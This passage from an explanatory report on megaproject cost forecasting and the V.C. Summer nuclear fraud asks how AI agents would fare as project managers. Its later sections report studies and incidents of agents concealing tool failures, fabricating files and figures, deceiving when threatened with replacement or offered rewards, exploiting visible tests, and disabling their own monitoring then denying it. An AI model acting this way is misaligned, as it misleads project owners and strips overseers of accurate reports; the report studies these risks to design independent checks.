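The value of r measures how well such judgments have predicted results, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). With a judgment of 1.10 and an r of 0.3, the forecast overrun is 1.30 and the expected cost about $2.6 billion. Planners who cannot show that their judgments have ever been right should use an r of 0 and stay at $2.78 billion. *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) adds that the method widens the range around the forecast until it matches the range of the class.

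To turn an expected cost into a budget, the owner has to decide how large a chance of overrun to accept. Oxford Global Project calculated that for light rail in Edinburgh, an owner who accepted a 50 percent chance of overrun needed to add 17 percent to the estimate, and one who accepted only a 20 percent chance needed to add 57 percent. If the same percentages applied to the $2.0 billion line, the two budgets would be $2.34 billion and $3.14 billion.

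Planners also risk counting the same allowance twice. The UK's Department for Transport warns that its measure of optimism bias in rail compares final costs with estimates that exclude contingency. A 20 percent bias on that measure therefore doesn't mean the whole budget was 20 percent too low. A planner who uses an uplift from past projects has to check what their estimates included and how far along the projects were.

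### Does the method improve forecasts?

Many governments believe that reference class forecasting works. *The Oxford Olympics Study 2016* (2016) lists the UK, the Netherlands, Hong Kong, Denmark and Switzerland among the places that have used it, and quotes Kahneman calling it the most important advice on accurate forecasting. In Britain, the Department for Transport's *TAG Unit A1.2 Scheme Costs* requires planners to base their adjustment for optimism on similar projects. However, adoption and praise are weak evidence that the method makes forecasts more accurate.

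The Department for Transport's research on rail is better evidence. With the uplifts and contingencies then in use, cost estimates rose by an average of only 7 percent across the stages of a rail project's development. That is well below the mean rail overrun of 39 percent, but the two figures measure different things, and nobody compared the projects with similar ones that had no uplift. The average could also include a few very large increases. And a budget can turn out accurate because people spent the uplift, as may have happened with the generous contingencies in Italy. The evidence therefore supports the claim that the method makes budgets more realistic on average, but it doesn't show that the method makes projects cheaper.

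Small reference classes are another weakness. *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (2017) draws on 25 completed road projects, which may be enough to estimate a typical overrun but provide almost no information about the worst one in fifty. The Department for Transport later paid for larger classes, and Oxford Global Projects' *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals* also extended them to earlier stages of the business case, when estimates are rougher.

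*Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) concedes that a good reference class is harder to find for new technology, but argues that most large projects use familiar technology and are unusual only in the place where they are built. A railway project managed by AI agents would be an exception, because its management would have no precedent even though its track and tunnels have plenty. Human-run rail projects would still be a sensible starting point, as transport projects were for Flyvbjerg's forecast of nuclear decommissioning.

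### Optimistic schedules without an optimistic planner

A planner who knows about the planning fallacy can still produce an optimistic schedule. *The Hidden Biases in Production Planning* describes a team planning a very large ammonia plant in a remote area. The team built a detailed schedule, added benchmark ranges from several contractors, ran a statistical simulation, and compared the output with a reference class. The simulation's 20th and 50th percentile durations looked reasonable, but it had badly underestimated the worst delays, so its average duration was too short.

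Some of the error came from the data, because the benchmarks described "typical" projects and left out the extreme ones. Some came from the simulation software, in which planners often give each task a triangular distribution. That distribution has a fixed maximum, so the simulation can never produce a value above it.

Planning from averages caused the rest. Suppose that a crew of 5 welders finishes 40 joints a day, a crew of 10 finishes 60, and a crew of 15 finishes only 70 because the welders get in each other's way. A planner who expects 10 welders on average will plan for 60 joints a day. If half the days have 5 welders and half have 15, the real average is 55, and a job of 6,600 joints takes 120 days instead of 110, even though the planner was not optimistic about the number of welders.

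An AI agent could easily repeat these mistakes. The fictional agent in Ball's story simulates its warehouse 10,000 times, but running more simulations doesn't help if the inputs leave out the bad cases. The same article reports that among 437 pipeline projects the median schedule overrun was zero and the mean was 17 percent. An agent that learned from the typical pipeline would be right about most pipelines but would underestimate the average overrun.

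The article also argues that bias gets too much attention compared with noise, the scatter in results that no estimator could have predicted from the available data. In its analysis of a simple cost model for 30 water pipelines, bias and noise each made up about half of the squared error. The exact split probably means little, because the median pipeline cost £17.9 million and one cost £1.4 billion. Still, because of noise, even an unbiased agent would be wrong about individual projects, often by a lot.

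### Agents overestimate their own working time

Recent AI agents tend to overestimate how long their own work will take, whereas people tend to underestimate it. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked three agents how long each of 222 computer tasks would take them, then timed them on separate runs without a deadline. The tasks came from 18 benchmarks and included coding, web research and document editing. The forecasts were too high in 83 percent of cases for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 66 percent for its newer GPT-6 Astra, and 63 percent for Anthropic's Fable 5.1. All three gave a median forecast of 15 minutes, but the median run took 6 minutes for Sol, 10 for Astra and 13 for Fable.

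*Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) found larger errors with older models on shorter tasks. Models overestimated durations by 4 to 7 times, often predicting minutes for tasks they finished in seconds, though two small open models had median estimates that were slightly too low. On six longer tasks with tools, estimates were off by 5 to 10 times.

Garikaparthi's explanation is that a model is trained on a great deal of text about how long tasks take people, but cannot observe its own speed, which depends on hardware it has no information about. When asked which of two tasks would take longer, GPT-5 was right on only 2 of the 11 pairs in which the harder-sounding task was quicker. It seems to have judged time by how difficult the tasks sounded.

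The *AgentTime* results only partly fit this explanation. In an early round, Fable 5 estimated that a skilled professional would need about four times as long as it would, and Sol estimated about three times as long. Both models therefore assumed they were faster than people, though perhaps not by enough. An agent that gives up early will also seem to have overestimated, because timing ends when it decides it has finished. But giving up early can't explain all the errors, since Garikaparthi found large ones on successful tasks too.

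Some of this bias is easy to correct. Sol's forecasts rose roughly in step with its actual times and were about three times too high on average, so a user could divide them by three, though the remaining errors on single tasks would still be large. Averages can also mislead. In the early round, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 guessed about an hour and a half for nearly every task. It looked well calibrated, with a mean forecast of 99 minutes against a mean runtime of 85, because its runs happened to average about that long.

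### Agents underestimate what they will spend

*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) reports that every model tested on coding tasks underestimated how many tokens it would use. Tokens are the chunks of text that a model reads and writes. Vendors usually charge by the token, so a low token estimate usually means a low cost estimate.

In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test with five models on box-pushing puzzles, searches, software repairs and a simulated warehouse. They recorded each run, replayed it to the same model turn by turn, and asked how much more it would need to finish. The model could give a range or declare the task impossible. In all 20 combinations of model and task, estimates that missed were more often too low than too high.

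Of these tests, the warehouse is the most like running a project. The agent buys and allocates stock over 24 simulated weeks, with limits on money, time and storage space. Its ranges contained the true remaining amount 17 to 50 percent of the time, depending on the model. People are poor at this too. According to *The Hidden Biases in Production Planning*, when untrained estimators give a range they are 90 percent sure of, they should usually be only 50 percent sure, and at most 70. The comparison is rough because the people and the models had different instructions.

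Lin and colleagues also compared the agents with a simple calculation that assumed the average spending per turn so far would continue. The agents usually did better on storage space, but the calculation was often just as good on cost. GAO's projection for the track crew works in much the same way, so an owner could use earned value as an easy check on an agent's forecast of final cost.

Training helps, but the benefit may not carry over to other work. After training on the warehouse, a small model gave cost ranges that were right 78.5 percent of the time. But when Lin and colleagues trained models on the puzzles and tested them on the searches, or the reverse, the models kept only 17 to 36 percent of their score. This matters for megaprojects because a model can't train on thousands of finished railways the way it can on thousands of simulated warehouses.

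### Agents overestimate their success

The most consistent finding is about whether the work will succeed. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 difficult software repairs. At several points, a second agent that ran on the same model as the first, and could read the code but not run it, estimated the chance of success.

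| Model | A quarter through | Halfway | Three quarters through | Reviewing the finished repair | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% | 27% |

The reviewers of finished work were far too confident, apparently in part because a finished repair looks convincing. For one repair that failed, an agent that had seen only the task estimated a 45 percent chance of success, because the solver would have to know the exact name of a setting in another program. A reviewer who saw the finished code thought the logic looked sound and estimated 82 percent.

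Newer models still have this problem. *Blind Spots* (October 2026) reported that every model tested on command-line tasks was overconfident before starting. The best calibrated, GLM-5.2, was too optimistic by 13 to 15 percentage points, and the worst, a much smaller model, by 38 to 41. The models lowered their forecasts on the harder set of tasks, but by less than their results fell.

Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, tested a much stronger model, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, on open problems in mathematics. The model chose problems it thought it had at least an even chance of solving. On the 87 that were still open and clearly stated, it forecast an average 62 percent chance of success and solved 9, or 10 percent. Solving nine open problems is impressive, but by its own forecasts it should have solved about 54. It often found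 a plausible way to reduce a problem to a simpler one and treated that as nearly a proof.

Some of this gap probably comes from the winner's curse, because the model picked the problems for which its estimates were most favorable. But that can't explain the software repair results, because Kaddour and colleagues drew those tasks at random.

Opus 5 was an exception in another early part of the *AgentTime* research. It usually scored its own finished programs more than 10 points too low, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored its own too high. On one very hard program, however, both guessed about 70 percent when their real scores were 7 and 14.5. So overconfidence isn't inevitable in a language model, and a buyer would have to test the particular model on the kind of work it would do.

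None of these tests shows that agents are more optimistic than people, because no one asked people to forecast the same tasks. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) points out that comparing models with people on long coding tasks would be expensive. It cites a study of trivia and drawings in which models judged their own accuracy about as well as people did, or better.

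### Adversarial review and second opinions

Kaddour and colleagues told the reviewer to look for bugs before giving an estimate, instead of asking it whether the repair was correct. This "adversarial" review cost 52 cents per repair, up from 23. Reviewers gave at least a 70 percent chance of success to 45 percent of failed repairs, down from 72 percent. In one case, an ordinary reviewer gave a small fix an 85 percent chance, while the adversarial reviewer gave it 25 percent after noticing that a later step would still drop the missing information.

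The new instruction lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's confidence by about the same amount on good and bad repairs, so the model did not get better at telling them apart. A simple statistical correction of the original scores worked better than the instruction. The other two models' confidence fell further on bad repairs, as an owner would want, but with only 100 tasks the difference could be chance.

Asking several models may help less than it seems. In 87 percent of cases, all three models made the same prediction before work began about whether a repair would succeed, but only 13 percent of those shared predictions were correct. Three models that are all optimistic give an owner little more information than one, so their agreement is less reassuring than agreement among three human experts would normally be.

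The statistical correction is reference class forecasting applied to the agent itself. If repairs that an agent rates at 73 percent succeed 35 percent of the time, the owner can treat a rating of 73 percent as 35 percent. This corrects the average, but the owner still doesn't know which repairs will fail. Researchers separately measure how well an agent distinguishes successes from failures, as the chance that it gave a randomly chosen success a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing would score 0.5. GPT-5.2-Codex scored 0.58 when reviewing finished repairs, while ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra scored 0.71 on the mathematics problems. Sol Ultra solved 4 of the 17 problems it rated most highly and 5 of the other 70, so its forecasts were useful for deciding what to try first, though not as probabilities.

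### Doubt in the middle of a task

In the table above, all three models' confidence fell as the work went on. The drop would not have given a manager a useful warning, because it was about as large on repairs that succeeded as on those that failed. For Claude Opus 4.5, it was slightly larger on the successes.

Barkan and colleagues found that confidence could also move the other way when they asked models for an estimate after every action on 499 software tasks. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident on average as they worked, and only one of the ten models, GPT-4o, became much less so. The trend may have reversed because the models in this study were judging their own work in progress. For most models, a change in confidence was not a dependable sign of trouble in either study.

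Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) offer a reason in *Last Step Matters*. They tested five open models on long research questions. On the same scale, where 0.5 is chance, the models' stated confidence scored 0.85 at the final step but no more than 0.60 halfway through. Agents often switch from one line of search to another, so their confidence halfway through may refer to an approach they later abandon. On one set of questions, 87 percent of runs included at least one such switch.

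Training may improve an agent's early warnings of failure. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) reports that training on the final outcomes of tasks made a weak agent's confidence a reliable early signal of failure. The method needs many attempts at a task with known results, but a megaproject is attempted only once.

### Why optimism about success matters more

An agent can be pessimistic about time and optimistic about success because it probably forms the two estimates in different ways. It can estimate duration from what people have written about how long such jobs take. It judges whether its work will succeed by looking at its own plan or output, which tends to look sensible because the agent wrote it to be sensible.

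An agent that overestimates how long its own work will take does almost no harm to a construction project. If it expects to spend 15 minutes revising a schedule and takes 6, the owner loses nothing. Wrongly believing that the revision is correct is more harmful, because the agent may then order steel for the wrong month.

Overconfidence about success also produces a schedule that is too short. Suppose that a step takes 10 days and the crew must repeat it until it works. If each attempt has a 73 percent chance of success, the step takes 14 days on average. If the true chance is 35 percent, it takes 29. An agent that padded every attempt by 30 percent, roughly Fable 5.1's average overestimate, would plan for 18 days and still be 11 days short. (The example borrows its percentages from software and assumes that the crew discovers each failure at once. On a real site, discovery may take months.)

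Small errors also add up when many parts must all be right. If ten design packages each have a 95 percent chance of being correct, and their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are correct is 60 percent. At 85 percent each, the chance is 20 percent.

In the experiment most like bidding for work, Barkan and colleagues offered models a series of nine coding contracts, chosen so that the model could complete about half. Each paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their own estimates, but the estimates were too high, so they accepted too many contracts. After a few losses, Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to turn down about half and made money. GPT-4.1 hardly changed and roughly broke even. No one had given the models a reason to overstate their chances, so this looks like honest optimism. Some models can learn from failure, but here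 the feedback came within minutes, and the owner of a railway may wait ten years for it.

### From computer tasks to construction

All of these agents worked on computer tasks, and nearly all the tasks had a test or an answer for checking whether the agent had succeeded. No known test has compared agents' forecasts with the final cost or duration of construction projects. *CEQuest* (2025) is the closest in subject, with 164 short questions on construction estimation, many of them multiple choice. A good score would show that a model knows the terms and methods of estimating, but not that it can predict what a project will cost.

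Research on forecasting world events is more relevant to the method. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a set of replayable forecasting exercises, includes instructions for agents to start from the base rate for a suitable reference class before looking at details. Xu et al. (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, conclude that such agents may come close to the accuracy of human crowds on selected questions, though expert forecasters remain an important benchmark. So agents can take the outside view when told to, but they don't seem to apply it to their own chances of success unprompted.

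Early in 2025, Flyvbjerg tested chatbots with simple questions, including one about the cost overrun on Boston's Big Dig highway project. His scathing *AI as artificial ignorance* (2025) concluded that AI puts rhetoric ahead of truth and sounds convincing even when it is wrong. Those tests are now out of date as a measure of AI's factual knowledge. The model that Khaitan and colleagues tested could search the literature and run calculations, and a computer checked its nine solutions. But Flyvbjerg's complaint that AI sounds convincing still describes fairly well what happened to the agents that reviewed finished repairs.

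An agent would add little by using the overrun table to multiply $2.0 billion by 1.39, which a spreadsheet can already do. Human planners have had the method since 2006, and where they ignored it, the arithmetic was hardly the obstacle. An agent could help by collecting data cheaply. *Delusion and Deception* describes collecting valid data as the hardest and slowest part of the method, and an agent could assemble a separate reference class for every bridge, station and contract, which few owners would pay analysts to do.

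Testing reference classes so quickly also creates a new risk. An agent that can try fifty in an afternoon will probably find one, perhaps a dozen short lines without tunnels, that makes $2.0 billion look safe. It might choose that class in good faith, because the planners believe their line is different. Owners can protect themselves by choosing the class before anyone sees its forecast.

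## Understated costs and false progress reports

A low cost estimate helps planners win approval, and a good progress report helps contractors get paid. Either group can produce a false figure without being optimistic. Strategic misrepresentation means deliberately understating cost or risk to get a project approved or keep it from being cancelled, and some planners have admitted to it.

### How competition rewards the lowest figure

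Suppose four contractors bid to supply signals for the imaginary rail line. The job will cost $100 million whichever one does it. The owner picks the lowest bid but ends up paying the full cost through claims for extra work.

| | All bid honestly | Only D cuts its bid by 20% | All cut by 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor A | $92.0 million | $92.0 million | $73.6 million |
| Contractor B | $98.0 million | $98.0 million | $78.4 million |
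| Contractor C | $102.0 million | $102.0 million | $81.6 million |
| Contractor D | $108.0 million | $86.4 million | $86.4 million |
| Winner | A | D | A |
| Overrun | 9% | 16% | 36% |

When all four bid honestly, A wins because it underestimated the cost the most. This is the winner's curse that Eliasson described for rail routes. When only D cuts its bid, D wins even though it expected the highest cost. That gives the other three a reason to copy D, and if they do, the overrun more than doubles.

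Projects compete for public money, so understating a project's cost can help it win funding over a better one. Suppose two towns each want a rail line that would cost $5 billion. The first town's line would be worth $7 billion to the public, and the second's $6 billion. The first town reports the true cost, but the second claims its line would cost $3.5 billion. The second line then appears to return $1.71 for every dollar spent, compared with $1.40 for the first. The government builds the second line, which is less valuable and overruns its claimed cost by 43 percent.

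Reference class forecasting doesn't fix this if the government applies the same uplift to both estimates. Adding 39 percent, the mean rail overrun, raises the honest estimate to $6.95 billion and the false one to $4.87 billion. The honestly estimated line looks barely worth building, while the other still seems to return $1.23 per dollar. Because the uplift is calculated from past projects, some of which had understated costs, it penalizes anyone who estimates honestly.

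An AI planner that estimated honestly would usually lose these contests. A construction firm might try several agents, or several sets of instructions for one agent, and keep whichever won the most contracts. The firm would then be selecting for low estimates without checking their accuracy, even if nobody told the agent to understate costs. This prediction is based on the incentives, not on any test of agents.

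### How bad news shrinks on the way up

Once construction starts, news of a delay passes from a foreman to a subcontractor, then to the main contractor, the owner's project team and the executives. Each person who passes it on has a reason to soften it. If a job is 10 weeks late and four people in turn understate the delay they heard about by only 20 percent, the executives hear that it is about 4 weeks late.

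Earned value is meant to replace these opinions with numbers, but someone still has to decide how much work is done. The track crew had laid 1 mile in 3 weeks for $2 million, a cost index of 0.5. Suppose the rails for the second mile are lying in place, but no one has aligned or welded them. If the foreman records that mile as 90 percent complete, earned value rises from $1 million to $1.9 million and the index from 0.5 to 0.95. The owner can prevent this by giving credit only for finished miles.

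Under that rule, a crew can still do the easy work first. Suppose three of the miles cross flat fields and cost $1 million each, while the fourth crosses a marsh and will cost $3 million, but the budget allows $1 million for every mile. A crew that starts with the fields will score a perfect 1 on both the cost and schedule indexes for three weeks, and the forecast total will be $4 million, although the real total is $6 million. An auditor who checked the entries in the record would find nothing wrong, because they are all true.

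Managers can also change the plan. If the owner approves a new baseline in which the crew was due to finish 1 mile by week 3 for $2 million, both indexes return to 1 without anyone laying more track. Projects sometimes need a new baseline because a plan that no one can follow is useless for directing work. But an owner who doesn't keep the old baseline can no longer tell how far the project has slipped.

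### V.C. Summer: the incentives

In 2008 the South Carolina utility SCANA and the state-owned utility Santee Cooper agreed to build two reactors at the V.C. Summer nuclear station. They estimated the cost at $9.8 billion and hired Westinghouse as lead contractor. In July 2017, after spending $9 billion, SCANA abandoned both reactors with construction less than half complete.

The fullest account is the *Complaint* (2020) in the US Securities and Exchange Commission's fraud suit against SCANA, its electric subsidiary and two executives. The details below come from it unless another source is named. They are allegations, although the complaint quotes many internal documents, and both companies later agreed to settle.

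SCANA had strong reasons to report good news. State law let it charge customers for the project's financing costs during construction, and it collected more than $1 billion this way. The state Public Service Commission could disallow those charges if it found SCANA had managed the project imprudently. SCANA also expected $1.4 billion in federal tax credits, but only if the reactors were running by January 1, 2021. (Some documents put the credits at $2.2 billion, which is the same benefit grossed up for taxes.) Kevin Marsh, the chief executive, and Stephen Byrne, who oversaw nuclear operations, received bonuses that depended partly on their oversight of the project.

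By March 2015, Westinghouse had finished about 15 percent of the construction. The schedule called for the first new reactor, Unit 2, to be finished in June 2019 and Unit 3 a year later, but at that rate only 30 percent of the project would be complete by mid-2019. On April 28, SCANA's nuclear team wrote in a memo that Westinghouse had "no credibility for developing a realistic schedule". Two days later, Byrne told financial analysts that SCANA fully anticipated both reactors would be finished on time. When an executive asked how to reconcile the memo with what SCANA had just told the Commission, a team member replied that it was "more like a tale of two projects".

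### What Bechtel found, and who heard about it

In August 2015, SCANA's lawyers hired the engineering company Bechtel to assess the project for $1 million. Bechtel presented its findings to SCANA's senior management, including Marsh and Byrne, on October 22. Five days later, SCANA announced an amended contract with Westinghouse that moved the completion dates by about two months.

| | Schedule in October 2015 | Bechtel's forecast | Dates SCANA announced | SCANA's estimate when it gave up |
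|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 2 | June 2019 | December 2020 to August 2021 | August 2019 | December 2022 |
| Unit 3 | June 2020 | June 2022 to June 2023 | August 2020 | March 2024 |

Bechtel's forecast was a best case that assumed SCANA would follow its recommendations and construction would speed up considerably. Bechtel also found that the owners lacked an adequate team to check the progress Westinghouse reported, and that Westinghouse's percent-complete figures had no firm basis.

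When Bechtel produced a draft report in November, SCANA's outside lawyer asked Bechtel to remove the completion forecasts and much of the criticism of management. Bechtel agreed to put the schedule findings in a separate document and left them out of its final report of February 2016. Meanwhile, on November 19, Marsh told the Commission that SCANA still believed the reactors would be ready in time for the tax credits.

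In March 2016 the Office of Regulatory Staff, the state agency that monitored the construction, formally asked whether SCANA had hired a consultant for the project. SCANA named two, who had been paid $5,000 and $25,000, and didn't mention Bechtel. Santee Cooper knew about Bechtel's findings, but SCANA persuaded it to keep quiet by agreeing to set up an independent review board. One SCANA executive said the company had agreed to the board "in return for flushing the Bechtel report".

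### Fictitious milestones and accurate numbers

In April 2016, SCANA's nuclear team told Marsh and Byrne how the contractor had made progress look better than it was. Workers had done tasks out of sequence to support what the team called a "fictitious milestone", setting a large module that everyone knew still needed a lot of work. The contractor had also kept changing its metrics and graphs, and had reset baselines so often that the team thought it was impossible to measure performance.

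Milestones brought payments as well as publicity. Westinghouse had proposed 27 milestones for June 2016, with payments totaling $156 million. It completed four, worth $23.1 million.

The percentage of construction completed was harder to disguise. To meet the announced dates, Westinghouse had to complete 3 percent every month, but in the first half of 2016 it completed 3.5 percent instead of the required 18. Workers were also taking more than twice the planned hours. That is equivalent to a labor cost index below 0.5, so they were about as inefficient as the track crew.

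SCANA's executives knew these numbers, but Byrne described the project differently to different audiences. On July 26, 2016, he told the board of directors that the project was missing most of its milestones and had no reliable schedule. Two days later he told analysts that he saw nothing that would change the completion dates. In August, when SCANA was trying to avoid paying Westinghouse for unfinished work, he told a dispute panel that Westinghouse might miss those dates and put the tax credits at risk. He gave the panel an accurate picture because this time it could save SCANA money. This is unusually clear evidence that the cause was incentives rather than the planner's judgment.

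### Collapse and prosecution

In 2016, SCANA chose to pay Westinghouse a fixed price of $3.345 billion for the remaining work. This should have protected SCANA from further overruns, but Westinghouse filed for bankruptcy in March 2017. SCANA then calculated that finishing the reactors would cost $8.8 billion. The public saw Bechtel's final report only in September 2017, after the governor obtained a copy from Santee Cooper. In January 2019, the Commission ruled that SCANA had acted imprudently since March 12, 2015, by misleading the Commission and others about the project and by hiding Bechtel's assessment.

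The criminal cases are firmer evidence than the civil complaint, but they cover less. The Justice Department's *Former SCANA CEO Pleads Guilty To Conspiracy* reports that Marsh admitted intentionally defrauding customers, and that he knew the tax credits were in danger "no later than late 2016", a year after Bechtel's presentation. On December 27, 2016, Westinghouse told Marsh and others that its costs would be much higher than expected, and its parent Toshiba told Marsh that it could not absorb the loss. When the Office of Regulatory Staff asked for detailed schedule information two days later, Marsh and his co-conspirators withheld what they had learned.

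The Justice Department's *Fourth and Final V.C. Summer Executive Sentenced for Misconduct* lists the sentences:

- Marsh received two years in prison and a $5 million penalty for conspiracy to commit mail and wire fraud.
- Byrne received 15 months for the same offense and had to pay more than $1 million.
- Jeffrey Benjamin, a Westinghouse senior vice president, received a year and a day and a $100,000 fine for causing SCANA to keep false records.
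- Carl Churchman, Westinghouse's project director, received six months of home detention for lying to federal investigators.

Westinghouse agreed to pay $21.25 million to help low-income customers. Under the proposed settlement in the SEC's *Energy Companies Agree to Settle Fraud Charges* (2020), SCANA would pay a $25 million penalty, and the two companies would give up another $112.5 million plus interest.

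SCANA's nuclear team blamed the reactors' delays on an incomplete design, defective modules and a shortage of materials and workers. Honest reporting would not have fixed any of these directly, but the false reports kept the owners paying. In the first half of 2016, according to Santee Cooper's chief executive, the owners paid Westinghouse $600 million for about 3 percent of the construction.

### Would an agent report honestly?

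An AI project manager has no bonus or career to protect and can't go to prison, so replacing Marsh with an agent would remove both a motive and a deterrent. But if the owner trains or instructs the agent to keep the cost index above 0.95, it can do so in the same ways people can, by starting with the fields, booking unfinished miles as complete or asking for a new baseline.

Training can encourage this behavior by accident. In 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, while trying to complete cybersecurity tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that in an earlier training run, agents had increasingly learned to exploit weaknesses in their environment when their proper tools were missing or broken. They sometimes earned rewards after doing so, which OpenAI says can reinforce the behavior. If a developer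 trained an agent on simulated projects and rewarded it for reported progress, the agent would probably learn to report progress even when it had made none.

Agents can also claim to have done work they haven't, even without any special pressure to do so. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models 200 simple tasks that involved reading or downloading a file, then broke the tools or supplied the wrong file. When the models couldn't open the file, they gave an answer anyway without reporting the problem in an average of 62.5 percent of cases. When the file they were supposed to download didn't exist, they wrote a fake one and presented it as real in an average of 45 percent of cases.

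This differs from the honest overconfidence of agents that believed a faulty repair was correct. In some of these runs, the agent logged that it had found no value for a drug dose, then gave a specific dose in its answer. Guo and colleagues don't claim that the models intended to deceive, though intent would probably matter little to an owner who ordered concrete because of a false report. The researchers suggest that training favors answers that look complete, and that agents treat an error message as a minor glitch.

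When Guo and colleagues stopped requiring answers in a fixed format, the share of failures that three of the models left unreported fell from between 87.5 and 95 percent to between 47.5 and 72.5 percent. A monthly construction progress form imposes the same kind of requirement if it has a box for "percent complete" but none for "I couldn't find out." Telling the same models not to guess and to report problems also helped, but they still hid 25 to 50 percent of failures.

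These models are old by now. GPT-5, one of the newest tested, never concealed that the file it was supposed to download didn't exist, but it failed to mention the broken file reader 62.5 percent of the time.

### What happens when the agent has something to gain

*DecepEval* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer models on 1,532 pairs of tasks from 28 professional fields, including energy and aviation safety. Both tasks in a pair had the same facts and tools, and the agent could finish both honestly. One task was neutral, and the other added one of four inducements: a threat such as replacement for missing a deadline, a reward, a gap in checking, or a conflict between goals. The table gives the share of runs with deceptive reports or actions, first without and then with the inducement.

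| Type of task | Mean of nine models | GPT 5.6-Sol | Claude Opus 5 | Grok 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using tools and reporting results | 10% → 51% | 2% → 37% | 9% → 36% | 6% → 55% |
| Coding | 10% → 37% | 2% → 32% | 20% → 64% | 5% → 40% |
| Long-running work | 31% → 87% | 2% → 48% | 58% → 83% | 3% → 100% |

The long-running tasks most resemble managing a project. New facts arrived partway through, and the agent had to correct an earlier record or decision, as a project manager must after reporting a module as set and then discovering how much work it still needs. Grok 4.5 handled this honestly in 97 percent of neutral runs, but almost never when it had an inducement. An owner who tested an agent only under neutral conditions would learn very little about how it behaves when it has an inducement.

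Rewards had more effect than threats in the tool-use tasks, but Claude Opus 5 deceived less often when more incentives were added. With a single incentive, it deceived in 58.7 percent of runs and refused the task in 24.2 percent. With all four, it deceived in 19.3 percent and refused in 57 percent, apparently because the request now looked suspicious. A SCANA employee reacted somewhat similarly, telling Marsh she wanted nothing to do with the company's SEC reporting because its disclosures scared her. But an ordinary milestone payment doesn't look suspicious, and an owner whose agent refuses can switch to another model.

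The researchers wrote the scenarios to encourage false reports, so these percentages don't estimate how often such reports would occur on a real site. Another model, Claude Fable 5, classified which runs were deceptive. It agreed with human reviewers on 97 of 100 sampled runs and was stricter than they were about subtle omissions. Because the same model scored both the neutral and induced runs, the increase between them is more informative than either percentage alone.

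False reporting also happens outside experiments. OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that an agent had removed a monitoring connection during a coding job and then told the user it hadn't, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

Newer models may misbehave less. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra drew roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Those flags cover more than false reports, and the number of flags is unknown, so half as many could still be a lot on a project with thousands of work packages.

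### The case for machines that keep records

The best argument for an AI project manager is that its false reports might be much easier to catch. At V.C. Summer, the evidence was spread among several companies with their own lawyers, and investigators took years to assemble it. An agent's orders, messages and tool results can all go into one log. In the experiment by Guo and colleagues, anyone who compared the log with the answer could have seen that the agent had made up the dose. Comparing site images with the schedule is already among the best-tested uses of AI in construction. A weekly drone survey with a camera good enough to show welds would quickly reveal that the foreman's second mile of track had none.

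Firms are unlikely to give one another this kind of access voluntarily, but an owner could make it a condition of using an agent. The owner could also have a second agent check every claim instead of a sample. I expect this would remove much of the softening of reports between the foreman and the executives, provided the measurements don't depend on the agent whose work they measure.

That independence has to be fairly strict. The agent must not be able to edit the log, switch off a sensor or choose which pictures people see. Byrne regularly showed analysts real photographs of construction while the project fell further behind. A SCANA executive later admitted to flying around the country "showing the same damn construction pictures from different angles". A checking agent that runs on the same model might also accept the same plausible mistakes. The log may not show why an agent acted as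 it did. The Stack's *Chief Scientist warns over "unchecked alien intelligence"* quotes OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra, which reports a "substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor the model's written reasoning.

*DecepEval* provides some support for independent checks. Deception under inducement was lowest on average in coding, and Xu and colleagues cautiously suggest that this is because a program can be run to see if it works. Claude Opus 5 still deceived in 64 percent of the coding runs. The agent could see some of the tests in the coding tasks, and one way to deceive was to exploit them. Owners should therefore keep at least some inspections hidden from the agent.

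The measurements must also cover the difficult part of the work. A camera would have confirmed that the module at V.C. Summer was in place but missed most of the remaining work. Credit for a module should wait until someone has tested it. The owner should also compare every forecast with the original baseline, even after approving new ones.

Even perfect measurement would have solved only part of the problem at V.C. Summer. Bechtel was independent of Westinghouse and correctly found that the completion dates were unrealistic, but it reported to SCANA, which hid the findings. An owner can hide its own drone survey in the same way. For sensors to protect customers and investors, the data would have to go straight to the regulator, and an owner in SCANA's position would have strong reasons to resist that.

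Sensors don't help before approval either, because there is no construction to monitor yet. A log could still show that the owner asked the agent for an estimate eleven times and submitted the lowest one, but only if someone could force the owner to hand over the log.

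## Errors where separate parts and teams meet

Contractors can report honestly, finish their own work to specification, and still deliver parts that don't work together. Progress reports rarely show these errors, because they count finished parts and the errors are in the interfaces between them. Interfaces come in four types, and each needs a different check.

| Type of interface | What has to match | Example on the imaginary rail line |
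|---|---|---|
| Physical | Size, position and connections | A swaying train must clear the tunnel wall |
| Functional | What one part does and what another needs from it | A train must be able to stop within the distance the signals allow |
| Contractual | Who supplies, installs and pays for what | Somebody must provide the cable between the power supply and the signal cabinet |
| Information | Data, units, formats and versions | The station designers must use the current tunnel drawings |

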